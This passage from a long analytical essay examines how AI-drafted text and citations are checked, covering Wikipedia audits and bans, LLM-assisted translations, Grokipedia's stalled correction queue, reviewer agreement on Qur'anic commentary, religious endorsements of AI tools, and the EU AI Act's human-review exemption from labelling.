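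As Wiki Education points out, a claim that fails verification may still be true, but a reviewer can't tell without researching the subject again. Its staff moved recent articles back to draft space, cut others to a few sentences, and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, although Wiki Education considered the content entirely made up.

### Why these errors pass a quick check

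A script can test whether a link opens or a book's catalogue number is real. In the audit, a perfect test of this kind would have caught the dozen or so articles with invented sources but missed roughly nine in ten of the articles with bad citations.

A quick human check isn't much better. Wiki Education says most of the edits it removed seemed acceptable at first reading. A reviewer who doesn't open the source sees nothing wrong, and a well-chosen title makes the claim more believable, as with the invented note that cites Oren's remark on grain prices.

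The chatbots had probably been trained on reference lists showing who wrote about a subject, but not on the works themselves. AI-generated commentary has the same weakness wherever a work is often cited but seldom available in full. A model could easily learn that a medieval scholar wrote on Genesis and then attribute to him a view he never held.

### What the audit leaves open

The two-thirds figure covers only articles chosen by a detector, so it isn't an error rate for AI-written text in general. The detector may have missed articles whose authors had rewritten the chatbot's prose, and those authors may also have been more careful with their sources.

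The audit also has no matched set of human-written articles. Students misread sources even when they write without AI, so some of the unflagged articles must contain bad citations too. If a third of them failed verification by the same standard, the difference between the groups would be only about half the headline figure. The staff could measure this by checking 60 unflagged articles from the same terms, mixed with flagged ones so that reviewers couldn't tell them apart. That would take about a third as long as the original audit if reviewers used the existing results for the flagged articles, or two-thirds as long if they rechecked 60 of those too.

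Wiki Education doesn't say how many claims had to fail before an article counted as a failure, or whether two people checked any article independently. The audit therefore gives no detection rate for the reviewers. Still, it is hard to believe that students working by hand would cite the wrong source in nearly every sentence, so the chatbots almost certainly made the citations much worse.

These chatbots date from late 2022 to mid-2025. Current models are much better and can often open the pages they cite. Wiki Education's mid-2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, still describes chatbot citations as often unverifiable but gives no new count.

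### Stepping in while students are still drafting

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began running students' edits, including practice drafts, through Pangram in near real time and automatically emailing students whose text was flagged. Only 314 of the 1,406 alerts in that period concerned live articles. Most came from early exercises, such as choosing an article or writing an outline, so in those cases staff could explain the problem before readers saw the text.

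Only 5% of that fall's participants triggered an alert in a live article. Wiki Education had expected about 25% from the earlier trend. In its 2026 update, it reports that the flagged share of students' work fell from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. (The 5% counts people and the 10% counts work, so they can't be compared.)

The emails and training probably account for some of the improvement, but no group of classes went without them for comparison. Students may also have learned to disguise chatbot text, and Wiki Education admits that it has no good way to measure how much of it Pangram misses. Pangram seems to rarely mistake ordinary human prose for chatbot text. When researchers tested it on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, it correctly classed all of them as human. It did wrongly flag bibliographies and outlines.

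Wiki Education uses an AI detector for triage because flagged text is likely to fail verification, but it doesn't treat a flag as proof that a model wrote the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to confirm every claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. If the student can do this, the text may go back. In 2025, instructors could also vouch for a text if they found the specific facts in the cited sources. Many tried and couldn't find them, often when checking work that students swore they had written themselves.

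### Paid translators who were told to check

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. OKA's *Instructions for editors* claims that models correctly translate more than 90% of the text, and asks translators to concentrate on proofreading, formatting and sources. It tells them to "briefly check" that a citation supports its statement, unless the source is behind a paywall.

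In January 2026 volunteer editors complained on a Wikipedia noticeboard. A copy of the discussion kept by the search company Kagi (2026) gives several examples. One English translation had a passage under the heading "River transport", although that section of the French article was empty. Another article, on the La Bourdonnaye family, cited page 147 of a book for the family's origin, but that page covers families from Cadelac to Cado. The book mentions the Bourdonnaye name on page 114, but not the origin that the article gave.

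Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer, checked the first few translations on a list to see whether known errors were isolated cases, and quickly found more. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some translations had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs whose sources were about something else.

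Some editors wanted to bar OKA's translators from editing articles directly, but the community settled on a milder rule. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification is blocked at the next example. Editors may then delete the translator's work without checking each piece, unless an established editor takes responsibility for it. This seems fair, because volunteers would otherwise have to research every sentence by someone who had already failed five times.

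### The association's reply

Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that errors "absolutely do occur". He said that OKA pays by the hour, sets no quotas and has senior editors review samples. His account, *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), adds that people have flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 published articles for problems like these.

That percentage is based on complaints, so it depends on how many articles people checked. Lebleu found errors quickly, which suggests that the error rate is higher, but a few articles from the top of a list aren't a random sample either. OKA could measure the rate by paying an outside reviewer to check the citations in 100 articles chosen at random.

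In late 2025, OKA studied 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. As with Nataf's corrections to the Kli Yakar, these figures cover only what the translators noticed.

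The study also recorded 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. OKA's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. At nine hours each, a 40-hour week produces four or five articles. Someone who published 20 would have two hours for each, including the translation, formatting and sources. Zimmermann acknowledges that some bad cases involved unusually high output for the hours worked, and says OKA now uses output mainly to spot such anomalies.

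By his account, in the most serious case the translator added content that wasn't in the original article and cited an unrelated page for it. He concludes that the risk comes mainly from translators filling gaps or drawing inferences, and less from translation itself. If he is right, machine-written commentary is at particular risk, because explanatory notes consist almost entirely of such additions.

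### A second model and a stricter rule

OKA is also adding a second model to compare the finished translation with the original article and list possible discrepancies. Zimmermann told 404 Media that early findings suggested this was "highly effective". In April he said, more cautiously, that OKA was testing it alongside manual review.

A comparison like this should catch the "River transport" passage, which had no counterpart in the French. But if the French article cites the wrong page, a faithful translation will cite it too, and the two versions will match. The model would need the cited book to find that error.

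OKA's new sourcing rule requires translators to leave out any sentence unless they have personally checked that the listed sources clearly support it. This is much more demanding than a brief check of whatever is free to read, and it will slow them down. OKA hasn't published any evidence of how well translators follow the rule.

### Wikipedia's ban and its two exceptions

In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a short rule against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Editors replaced it in March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

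Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. One lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after human review, as long as the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a version that narrows "refinements" to "basic copyedits". The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, and heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that this ban also exempts translation.

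The other exception covers translation from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, the editor must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. The editor must also check the original article's sources and be sure that the translation reflects them fairly. An unreviewed translation may stay in draft space if it carries a label asking for review.

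Volunteers had a practical reason for the ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that reports about language models were overwhelming people. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal understanding that editors put enough work into their contributions to spare others the cleanup. Chatbots make it very easy to break that understanding without meaning to.

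Zimmermann objects that a blanket restriction also rules out careful, disclosed experiments. He has a point, since the ban covers an AI-written paragraph even if the editor who adds it has read every source. But other editors can't tell that paragraph from an unchecked one without reading the sources themselves, and the ban is meant to spare them that work. The ban seems right for a site where anyone can add text and volunteers fix it. A commentary publisher has less need for a ban, because it chooses who drafts and can require a record of the checks.

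Even with the ban, someone still has to read the sources in a disputed case. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions. It advises editors to consider whether the text complies with the site's content policies, which include verifiability.

### Grokipedia's unanswered corrections

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses a model to both write and review its articles. It now has over six million articles. Readers can suggest corrections, and the model is supposed to approve or reject each one in a public queue. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

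*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggestions and found that decisions on them had stopped around 24 April. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The articles also appeared frozen, since none of the text had changed between archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after decisions stopped. Readers had repeatedly asked Grokipedia to add SpaceX's stock market launch in June, without success.

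Before the halt, the model accepted 76.5% of factual suggestions, which made up nearly all suggestions. If it had accepted the waiting ones at the same rate, the encyclopedia would have almost 10,000 more corrections. Some of those would have been wrong, since a decision made in three minutes doesn't show that the model read a source.

The public log isn't reliable either. After a mass rewrite in March, the software relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected because it could no longer find the sentences they referred to. Nine of ten approved corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

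Wikipedia also has unchecked claims and slow repairs, but anyone can change an article and see who changed it before. Grokipedia's readers depend on a single reviewer, and nobody announced it when that reviewer stopped. Publishers who put a "report an error" button beside machine-written notes face a similar but smaller risk. They could reduce it by publishing the number of unanswered reports and the date of the latest decision.

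### What it costs to check a citation

A model writes a cited sentence in seconds, but a person checking it has to obtain the source, find the relevant passage and read enough to understand it. Nobody appears to have published a measured time for checking one citation. The nearest figure is OKA's nine hours per article, which also includes translation and formatting. Zimmermann calls verification the most time-consuming step, but the published results don't give its share of the time.

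Wiki Education reported that its audit took half of its staff a month, but did not say how many people that was. One person working full-time for a month, about 160 hours, would have 54 minutes for each of the 178 articles. A team of five would have about four and a half hours for each. Wiki Education believes verifying such articles takes its staff far longer than researching and writing them from scratch would.

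That is plausible, because an unsupported claim takes longer to check than a supported one. Suppose a source is ten pages long and a reviewer reads a page in two minutes. The reviewer finds a supported claim after ten minutes on average, but needs 20 minutes to read the whole source and establish that a claim is missing. An article with 30 such citations takes five hours to check if they all support the text and ten if none do. Searching a digital copy is faster, but the source may word the same fact differently, so a failed search doesn't prove that the claim is missing.

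A reviewer can stop checking a very bad article early. If 90% of its claims fail, five chosen at random will almost certainly include a failure. If only 10% fail, all five will pass 59% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good for finding articles like those Wiki Education removed, but much worse for finding a few bad citations in an otherwise careful commentary.

Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026) reports that students in this one program added 49,500 references in a single term. At ten minutes each, checking them once would take 8,250 hours, or five and a half years for one person working 1,500 hours a year. As with the Aruch HaShulchan, the backlog grows whenever drafting is faster than checking.

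Asking the writer for a quotation moves much of this checking to the person who should have done it already. A student who has read the source can copy the right paragraph in about a minute. A reviewer can then search the source for those exact words and compare two short passages, instead of reading ten pages to confirm that the claim isn't there. Wiki Education is also adding an exercise in which students try to verify flagged text that past participants wrote, which should teach them how often the source lacks the claim.

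Commentary publishers could require the same of a model. The model would quote the exact words that support each note, and a script would confirm that those words appear in the cited edition. The scholar would only have to judge whether they prove the claim, though the dermatology experiment showed how hard that judgment can be. The method also works only if the publisher has a searchable copy of the source, so somebody would have to scan many older commentaries first.

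## Qur'anic commentary and reviewers who disagree

Two scholars of the Qur'an can check every source behind a note and still disagree about approving it, because their schools read the verse differently. The publisher then has to work out whether one of them has missed an error or each is right by the standards of their own school. Checking a claim on Wikipedia is different, because two reviewers who open the same source should agree on whether it contains the claim.

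Works of tafsir, or Qur'anic commentary, can differ on the meaning of a single phrase. Verse 9:60 lists eight uses for zakat, the alms that Muslims owe, and one of them is *fī sabīlillāh*, "in the path of God". *Between Machines and the Tafsīr Tradition* (Saifullah, Wahid and Fazrian, 2026) compares how three classical commentators interpreted the phrase. Al-Tabari (d. 923) took it to mean people who go out to fight, rich or poor. Al-Qurtubi (d. 1273) set out a range of legal opinions without adopting any of them as the meaning of the verse. Under one of those opinions, a rich soldier must borrow money before he takes alms. Ibn Kathir (d. 1373) limited the phrase to fighters who weren't on the army's pay register, but recorded that some authorities also included the pilgrimage to Mecca.

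A reviewer who follows al-Tabari would approve a note that explains the phrase as "fighters", but one who thinks the alms may also pay for pilgrims would call it incomplete. Sunni Muslims have four main legal schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Shia Muslims have their own. Theologians also disagree about verses that mention God's hand, so a translator who writes "hand" and one who writes "power" have taken different sides in an old debate. Rohim (2026) studied how two language models translate such expressions and concluded that readers shouldn't regard the translations as doctrinally neutral.

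Most questions in Islamic finance don't divide the schools this sharply. *SAHM* (2026), a set of test questions on the subject, reports a significant dispute in 14.4% of its items. The share is 22% for zakat and 8% for the rules on interest.

### One scholar and 1,178 answers

*OntologyRAG-Q* (Al-Azani, Alowifeer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about the Qur'an from books of tafsir. The system divides a commentary into pieces, one for each verse or group of verses, and adds details such as the chapter's name. It then retrieves the six pieces closest to the question, and a language model answers from those alone.

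One scholar of Islam graded 1,178 answers from 1 (totally incorrect) to 5 (totally correct and accurate) while viewing the source passage and a reference answer. The paper reports 69.52% accuracy and 74.36% correctness, describing accurate answers as correct and detailed, and correct answers as valid but perhaps less precise.

The grades show what these percentages probably count. The scholar gave 720 fives, 62 fours, 59 threes and 35 twos, which leaves 302 ones. The correctness figure is exactly the share of answers that scored 2 or more. The accuracy figure matches an average in which a five earns full marks, a four earns four-fifths, and so on, but a one earns nothing:

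(720 × 5 + 62 × 4 + 59 × 3 + 35 × 2) / (1,178 × 5) = 69.52%

Only 61% of the answers got a five, so anyone who reads "accuracy" as the share of fully correct and detailed answers will overrate the system by about eight percentage points.

Counting a two as correct seems reasonable, because when the researchers looked at those answers again, they judged them generally correct, though different from the reference answer. Some answers that scored three or four had also lost marks because they came from another part of the same commentary. A reference answer can therefore be too narrow even when only one book is involved.

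Because a single scholar reviewed the answers, readers cannot tell how much the result depends on that person's strictness. If a second scholar had failed every answer that scored 2 or 3, correctness would have dropped to 66%. The paper reports 72% agreement between annotators, but only on how they sorted the questions into types.

### A reviewer who changed nothing

*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* relied even more on machines. Its researchers asked three systems, GPT-4o, Ansari AI and Fanar, to write an essay on each of 50 titles taken from blog posts by Islamic scholars. Two AI graders assessed the 150 essays. One, built on OpenAI's o3 model, looked up quotations and scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The other compared the three essays on each title.

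A single human evaluator, whose qualifications the paper doesn't give, reviewed the graders' output and changed nothing. The researchers call this a useful sanity check, but the review is weak evidence that the scores are right. There were 900 scores (six for each of 150 essays), and two people marking them independently would almost certainly differ on some. The evaluator probably checked whether each score looked reasonable, and people who start from a machine's answer tend to accept it.

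The first grader's log includes both good and doubtful decisions. One essay described the animal sacrifice at Eid al-Adha as recommended but not obligatory. The grader noted that most scholars agree but that Hanafis consider it obligatory, and marked the claim "incomplete rather than false", as a careful reviewer should. On birthdays, however, the grader marked an essay down for understating a prohibition that the grader had found on one website of religious rulings. A scholar who permits birthday celebrations would have objected, and a second human reviewer might have changed the entry.

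The researchers themselves propose panels of three to five scholars from different schools, regions and specialties.

### Agreement beyond chance

A publisher with two or more reviewers can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance that researchers also use on model judges. Suppose two scholars each approve 80 of 100 notes, with these results:

| | Second scholar approves | Second scholar rejects |
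|---|---|---|
| First scholar approves | 70 | 10 |
| First scholar rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 notes, but chance alone would have produced agreement on 68, with 64 joint approvals (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 joint rejections (0.2 × 0.2):

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The table shows why the figure is so low. The scholars agreed on only 10 of the 30 notes that at least one of them rejected. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts.

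Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the notes are good. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, yet their kappa was 0.067 because almost every label was "correct". Suppose two scholars each reject 2 of 100 notes. If they reject different ones, they agree on 96 and kappa is −0.02. If they share one rejection, they agree on 98 and kappa is 0.49. Because one note can change kappa this much, a publisher with a good draft should print the four counts (notes both accept, notes both reject, and notes each scholar alone rejects) as well as the kappa.

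### Two raters and one disputed phrase

Reported agreement among reviewers of Islamic material ranges from very good to hardly better than chance. In *IslamicTurathBench*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha) among experts who rechecked test questions drawn from 35 classical works. The team had worded the questions to name a source, author or school wherever scholars might otherwise give different valid answers.

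*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 for agreement between people who judged 200 answers. Each question had one accepted answer, and the paper leaves disputed cases for later work. Excluding disputed cases therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement, although these annotators may not have been scholars.

The lowest agreement between raters comes from Saifullah and colleagues' study of "in the path of God". In June 2026, they asked each of seven AI systems about the phrase four times. Two raters scored the 28 answers from 0 to 2 on eight points, such as whether the answer attributed opinions correctly. The raters gave the same score in 94 of 223 cases (42.2%), and their kappa was 0.065. Kappa rises to 0.227 when large disagreements count more than small ones, which is closer to how Gaben and colleagues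 calculated theirs.

Saifullah and colleagues attribute the low kappa to lopsided scores and prefer the agreement percentages. That defense is not very convincing, because a kappa of 0.065 implies that chance alone would have produced about 38% agreement, only four points less than the raters achieved. They also note that 94.6% of the scores were within one point of each other, but on a three-value scale, two people choosing at random would be that close 78% of the time.

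The raters were comparing each answer with the same three commentaries, not giving their own views of the disputed phrase, and their lists of errors suggest that they disagreed because they noticed different things. One recorded 137 errors and the other 111, and only 25 pairs overlapped, so each rater found about a fifth of what the other did. The formula for two readers' lists, applied to Nataf's work above, would put the total at about 600 errors, of which the raters found about 220. The real total may be lower, since two people can divide up the same fault differently, but both raters evidently missed many errors.

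Low agreement therefore doesn't show that reviewers belong to different schools. To find out whether they do, a publisher has to look at the notes on which they disagree. The two raters met and went through all 129 differing scores with the source texts. They settled 79 in favor of one rater and 39 in favor of the other, and gave 11 a new score.

### Which disagreements to put to a vote

Reviewers should settle factual errors by checking sources rather than by voting. One essay in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* cited the verse "There is no compulsion in religion" as 2:62 instead of 2:256. Anyone with a Qur'an can confirm that error, even if other reviewers missed it. Saifullah and colleagues sensibly kept errors that only one rater had recorded, after checking them against the sources. They would have kept 25 errors if they had required both raters to report each one.

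Voting on differences between schools also lets the largest school win. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different views. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed a test of agreement with the whole pool. Averaging ratings is no better, because it can hide disagreement. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate AI answers were, and each of the 50 most disputed answers received both the lowest and the highest possible rating. An average would make such an answer look mediocre, even if no rater thought it was.

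The Eid sacrifice shows how the choice of panel affects a note. Suppose a draft explains only that the sacrifice is recommended. A Shafi'i reviewer might well approve it, but a Hanafi would not. Three Shafi'i reviewers could approve it unanimously, and their agreement would look like proof that the note was sound. On a panel with one scholar from each Sunni school, the Hanafi would object but could be outvoted three to one. The publisher would then print the same one-sided note with the apparent backing of all four schools.

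If the note instead reads "Hanafis consider the sacrifice obligatory, while most other scholars recommend it", all four reviewers can approve it. Each now judges whether the note describes their school correctly, a factual question they can check against a source.

The table compares the reviewing time for a commentary with one note on each of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses, if each reader spends five minutes per note. The last row assumes that 14.4% of the notes involve a dispute, as in the finance questions, though the share in tafsir could be quite different.

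| Arrangement | Errors of fact | Differences of school | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | One chance to catch each | Depend on whom the publisher hired | 520 |
| Three reviewers from one school | Three chances | Nobody notices them | 1,560 |
| Four reviewers from different schools, who vote | Four chances, if one proven objection is enough | Reviewers see them, readers don't | 2,080 |
| Attributed alternatives, with one reviewer for every note and three more for disputed ones | One chance for most notes | Readers see them | about 745 |

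Presenting several opinions and attributing each one seems the best choice for disputed verses, and al-Qurtubi's commentary is a respectable precedent. But every attribution is another claim to check, and the systems in the 2026 study were poor at attributing opinions. Someone also has to decide which opinions to include, and a reader who wants to know what to do may find several answers unhelpful.

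The publisher also has to find the disputed notes, and a reviewer from one school may not recognize them. For legal subjects, reference works can help. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) took rulings from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia that sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools, and a publisher could check its own list of topics against that encyclopedia. There is still little research on the problem. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues warn in *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities* that models reduce legal disagreements to a single answer, but they tagged only five of the 160 papers they surveyed as covering the schools and their differences.

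Reviewers' specialties matter as well as their schools. Gaben and colleagues had three professors of Islamic studies answer 148 questions across seven fields without consulting books. They averaged 0.75 out of 1, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90. The test was meant to show what a good generalist knows, and a specialist with a library would presumably do much better. A publisher should therefore give the notes on hadith to a hadith scholar and allow time to look things up.

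### What an endorsement conveys

Readers may also rely on a religious body's name, and they can easily assume the body checked more than it did. In March 2026 the Orthodox Union, an American Jewish organization best known for certifying kosher food, released Ohrbit, a free app for studying Torah. The app recommends lectures and articles and has a chatbot that answers questions about them.

The Union makes its case for the app in its own magazine, Jewish Action. *Spotify for Shiurim?* says the content comes only from trusted sources. Rabbi Gil Student, who directs the Union's publications, says in the article that the chatbot doesn't give definitive answers on Jewish law and tells people to take practical questions to their rabbi. He adds that it is the only chatbot he knows of that tells users when it has no source. Others do this too, including the tafsir system above, which gave some form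 of "I don't know" 139 times.

Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, criticized the app in a talk there. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* reports his view that people shouldn't use AI to resolve rabbinic debates. Since the Union itself warns against relying on the app for practical law, he said, "one wonders what purpose there is in putting it out."

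The two sides are closer than this suggests. *Beyond the Hype* (Wiederblank, 2026) offers instructions that users can paste into ordinary chatbots. One of them reads "This tool is not a Rabbi" and sends legal questions to a rabbi, as Ohrbit does. Student told JNS that AI shouldn't replace human effort (*Many appear duped by AI ‘rabbi’ with 100,000 social-media followers*). They disagree mainly about whether a warning is enough. The Union vouches for the library behind the chatbot, but nobody can approve an answer before the chatbot writes it. People who trust the Union's symbol on food may not notice that the Union hasn't approved the chatbot's answers.

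Bishop David O'Connell of Trenton, New Jersey, ran into a similar problem with *Chatting with the Bible*, a printed book that retells 70 Bible stories. The Pillar reports that ChatGPT wrote the retellings, which make up nearly all of the text. Joe Springer, a clinical therapist, wrote the prompts and a reflection of two or three sentences after each story. A press release then announced a "Catholic Church endorsement" from O'Connell.

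The bishop's statement praised Springer's "thoughtful reflections on the scriptures" and didn't mention AI. O'Connell withdrew the endorsement after Catholics in the diocese raised questions. A spokesperson said that O'Connell had known of some use of AI, though it isn't clear how much, and that Springer had assured him the work followed the pope's guidance. The bishop had seen the book as a possible aid to reflection and had never formally approved it. The publisher blamed a miscommunication and apologized.

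Springer defends the book as a collaboration. He says he disclosed the use of ChatGPT, went over each story many times and edited passages that seemed to go too far, though he adds that he isn't a theologian. The stories are about 400 words each and total some 28,000 words. A theologian checking 500 words an hour could have reviewed them in about 56 hours, so a proper review was feasible.

The Catholic Church has a more precise form of approval for such cases. A *nihil obstat* records that a censor found nothing contrary to the faith, and an imprimatur is a bishop's permission to publish. Neither means the officials agree with the book. A publisher of tafsir could be as specific. TafsirTool, whose shaykhs spot-check its entries, could print beside each checked entry the reviewer's name and school, and whether they confirmed the sources, the entry's account of their own school, or both.

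## The EU AI Act, where human review can remove the duty to label

Human review of some AI-written text now has a legal effect in the European Union, so regulators have had to define it. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that they did so. This duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

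The exemption requires both human review and someone responsible for the text, so a publisher whose scholars read everything must still label the text if nobody is responsible for it.

The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers had amended the Act a few weeks earlier, but Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the amendment delayed a different duty, which requires makers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. That delay ended on 2 December and did not apply to publishers.

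Text published before August needs no label, so the rule doesn't affect Sefaria's Kli Yakar, which came out in February. The rule does apply to a note that a model wrote in July if the publisher released it in September.

Two documents explain how to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the law but aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The second is a code of practice written by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act. Signing doesn't prove compliance, though authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code.

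### Which commentary the rule covers

A publisher outside the EU has to comply if it foresees people in the EU using the text, so the rule probably covers most websites open to the whole world. Someone who posts notes as a hobby may be exempt, because the Act leaves out personal, non-professional use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats an activity as professional if it regularly earns money or is part of a business or occupation.

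Article 50(4), including its rule on human review, doesn't cover a chatbot's answer that only the person who asked can see, since nobody has published it. No scholar can check such an answer before that person reads it. The Act separately requires the chatbot's maker to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* notes that the guidelines exempt AI makers from the duty to mark AI translations. Publishers don't get the same exemption. The European Commission lists AI-supported translations that a person has reviewed among the texts that need no label, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need a label.

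### Is scripture a matter of public interest?

Commentary is clearly meant to inform, since the guidelines count any text meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. It is less clear whether commentary concerns the public interest, which the European Commission describes as matters relevant to society at large that merit public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list of topics includes politics, the justice system, fundamental rights, public security, health, and cultural developments that people may debate. Religion isn't on the list, and none of the examples involves scripture.

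Commentary on a law in force almost certainly counts as text on a matter of public interest, and a historical note about a border that two countries still dispute might too. A note on the grammar of a Latin inscription on a Roman altar almost certainly doesn't.

A religious commentary can contain some notes that the rule covers and others that it doesn't. Luntschitz's argument about trees and people is unlikely to need public scrutiny, but a note on Qur'an 9:60 that explains whether alms may pay for fighters could well touch on public security. A publisher could argue that its notes only help believers study their own text, and an authority could answer that people often argue in public about what scripture permits. Most verse-by-verse notes probably fall outside the rule and a minority fall inside it, but this will remain uncertain until an authority or a court decides a case.

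Deciding which of the 6,236 notes concern the public interest would take about 104 hours at one minute each. A publisher in doubt would do better to label them all.

### What counts as review, and what records it needs

The European Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power.

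Spell-checking, having an editorial policy, and approving a text without engaging with it don't count as human review. Neither does automated review, however good it is, so a publisher that relied only on a panel of AI models, like the one in the Pali study, would still have to label its text. The exception is partly about having a person answer for the text, which a better model doesn't change, though the rule may look increasingly odd as models get better at checking.

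A publisher can also lose the exemption after a proper review. If a model substantially rewrites the notes after the scholar has signed off, the new version needs a label or another review.

Article 50(4) doesn't mention records, but in a March draft of the code, the European Commission (2026) proposed that publishers who use the exception record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, along with an overview of their review procedures and the staff assigned to them. Further details about the review were optional. The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists (2026) had objected to an earlier version, calling its documentation requirements a direct interference with editorial freedom.

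The final code calls for "appropriate policies" on review before publication and a responsible person or organization (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Regulated media can rely on their existing procedures. Other publishers have to set up a review process and name someone responsible (Bristows, *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Most publishers of commentary are presumably in this second group.

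These requirements are modest. 84000 already asks translators for more on its disclosure form, including the prompts they used. A publisher would still be wise to record who read which passages, because it may have to prove to an authority that the review took place.

### Three invented publishers

Suppose three publishers each release 10,000 AI-drafted notes on a national asylum law, which is clearly a matter of public interest. In each set, 200 notes contain an error. All three publishers have accepted editorial responsibility and published their contact details. The first has a scholar check every line, the second has a scholar check a random 1% of the notes, and the third has an editor approve the notes in batches without reading them. The table lists the first publisher twice, once with a good reviewer and once with a poor one.

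| Review | Notes read | Errors left | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line, by a scholar who finds 90% of errors | 10,000 | 20 | No |
| Every line, by a scholar who finds 50% of errors | 10,000 | 100 | No |
| A random 1%, by a scholar who finds 90% of errors | 100 | about 198 | Probably, on the unread notes |
| Batches approved unread | 0 | 200 | Yes |

The first publisher clearly doesn't have to label its notes, provided that the scholar knows asylum law and checks facts as well as wording. The third publisher clearly does, because the guidelines exclude "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". It might avoid detection if it left off the label, since its notes look the same as the first publisher's from outside. An authority that asked for the editor's working hours would soon see the difference. But Garina (2026) warned in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of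 Practice, Explained*, before the rule took effect, that much would depend on how authorities assess compliance in practice.

The second publisher's case is open because the guidelines don't mention sampling, but the stricter reading, under which checking a sample isn't enough, seems more likely to win. The publisher could argue that the law requires only "a process" of review, that its editor exercises control by rejecting the whole set if the sample is bad, and that editors-in-chief don't personally check every fact in a newspaper either. However, somebody at the newspaper is supposed to have checked each article, whereas nobody has examined 9,900 of these notes. The publisher could leave the 100 checked notes unlabelled and label the rest.

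The second publisher may know the most about its own errors. If the scholar finds two errors in the sample, the publisher can report an error rate of about 2%, with a 95% range from 0.2% to 7%, before allowing for any the scholar missed. The first publisher has a much better text but can't say how many errors remain unless it also tests its reviewer. The exception takes into account whether the text was reviewed but not whether its error rate was measured.

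### Someone to answer for the text

The rule requires the person or organization with editorial responsibility for an unlabelled text to have ultimate legal responsibility for its publication, including the review. The European Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find, so that readers know where to report mistakes. Anyone who thinks a publisher has broken the rule can also complain to the national authority.

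Readers may never learn who checked the text. A company can hold editorial responsibility, and its details may appear in a website's terms and conditions. The AI label can't be hidden there because, according to the guidelines, people often don't read them. Readers also may not learn that a model wrote the draft, since the exception lets the publisher omit the AI label. Sefaria keeps an AI symbol on text its staff have reviewed, which tells readers more than the exception requires.

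Neither Article 50(4) nor the guidelines set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a publisher can drop the label whether its scholar misses a tenth of the errors or half of them.

### Green's objection to human oversight

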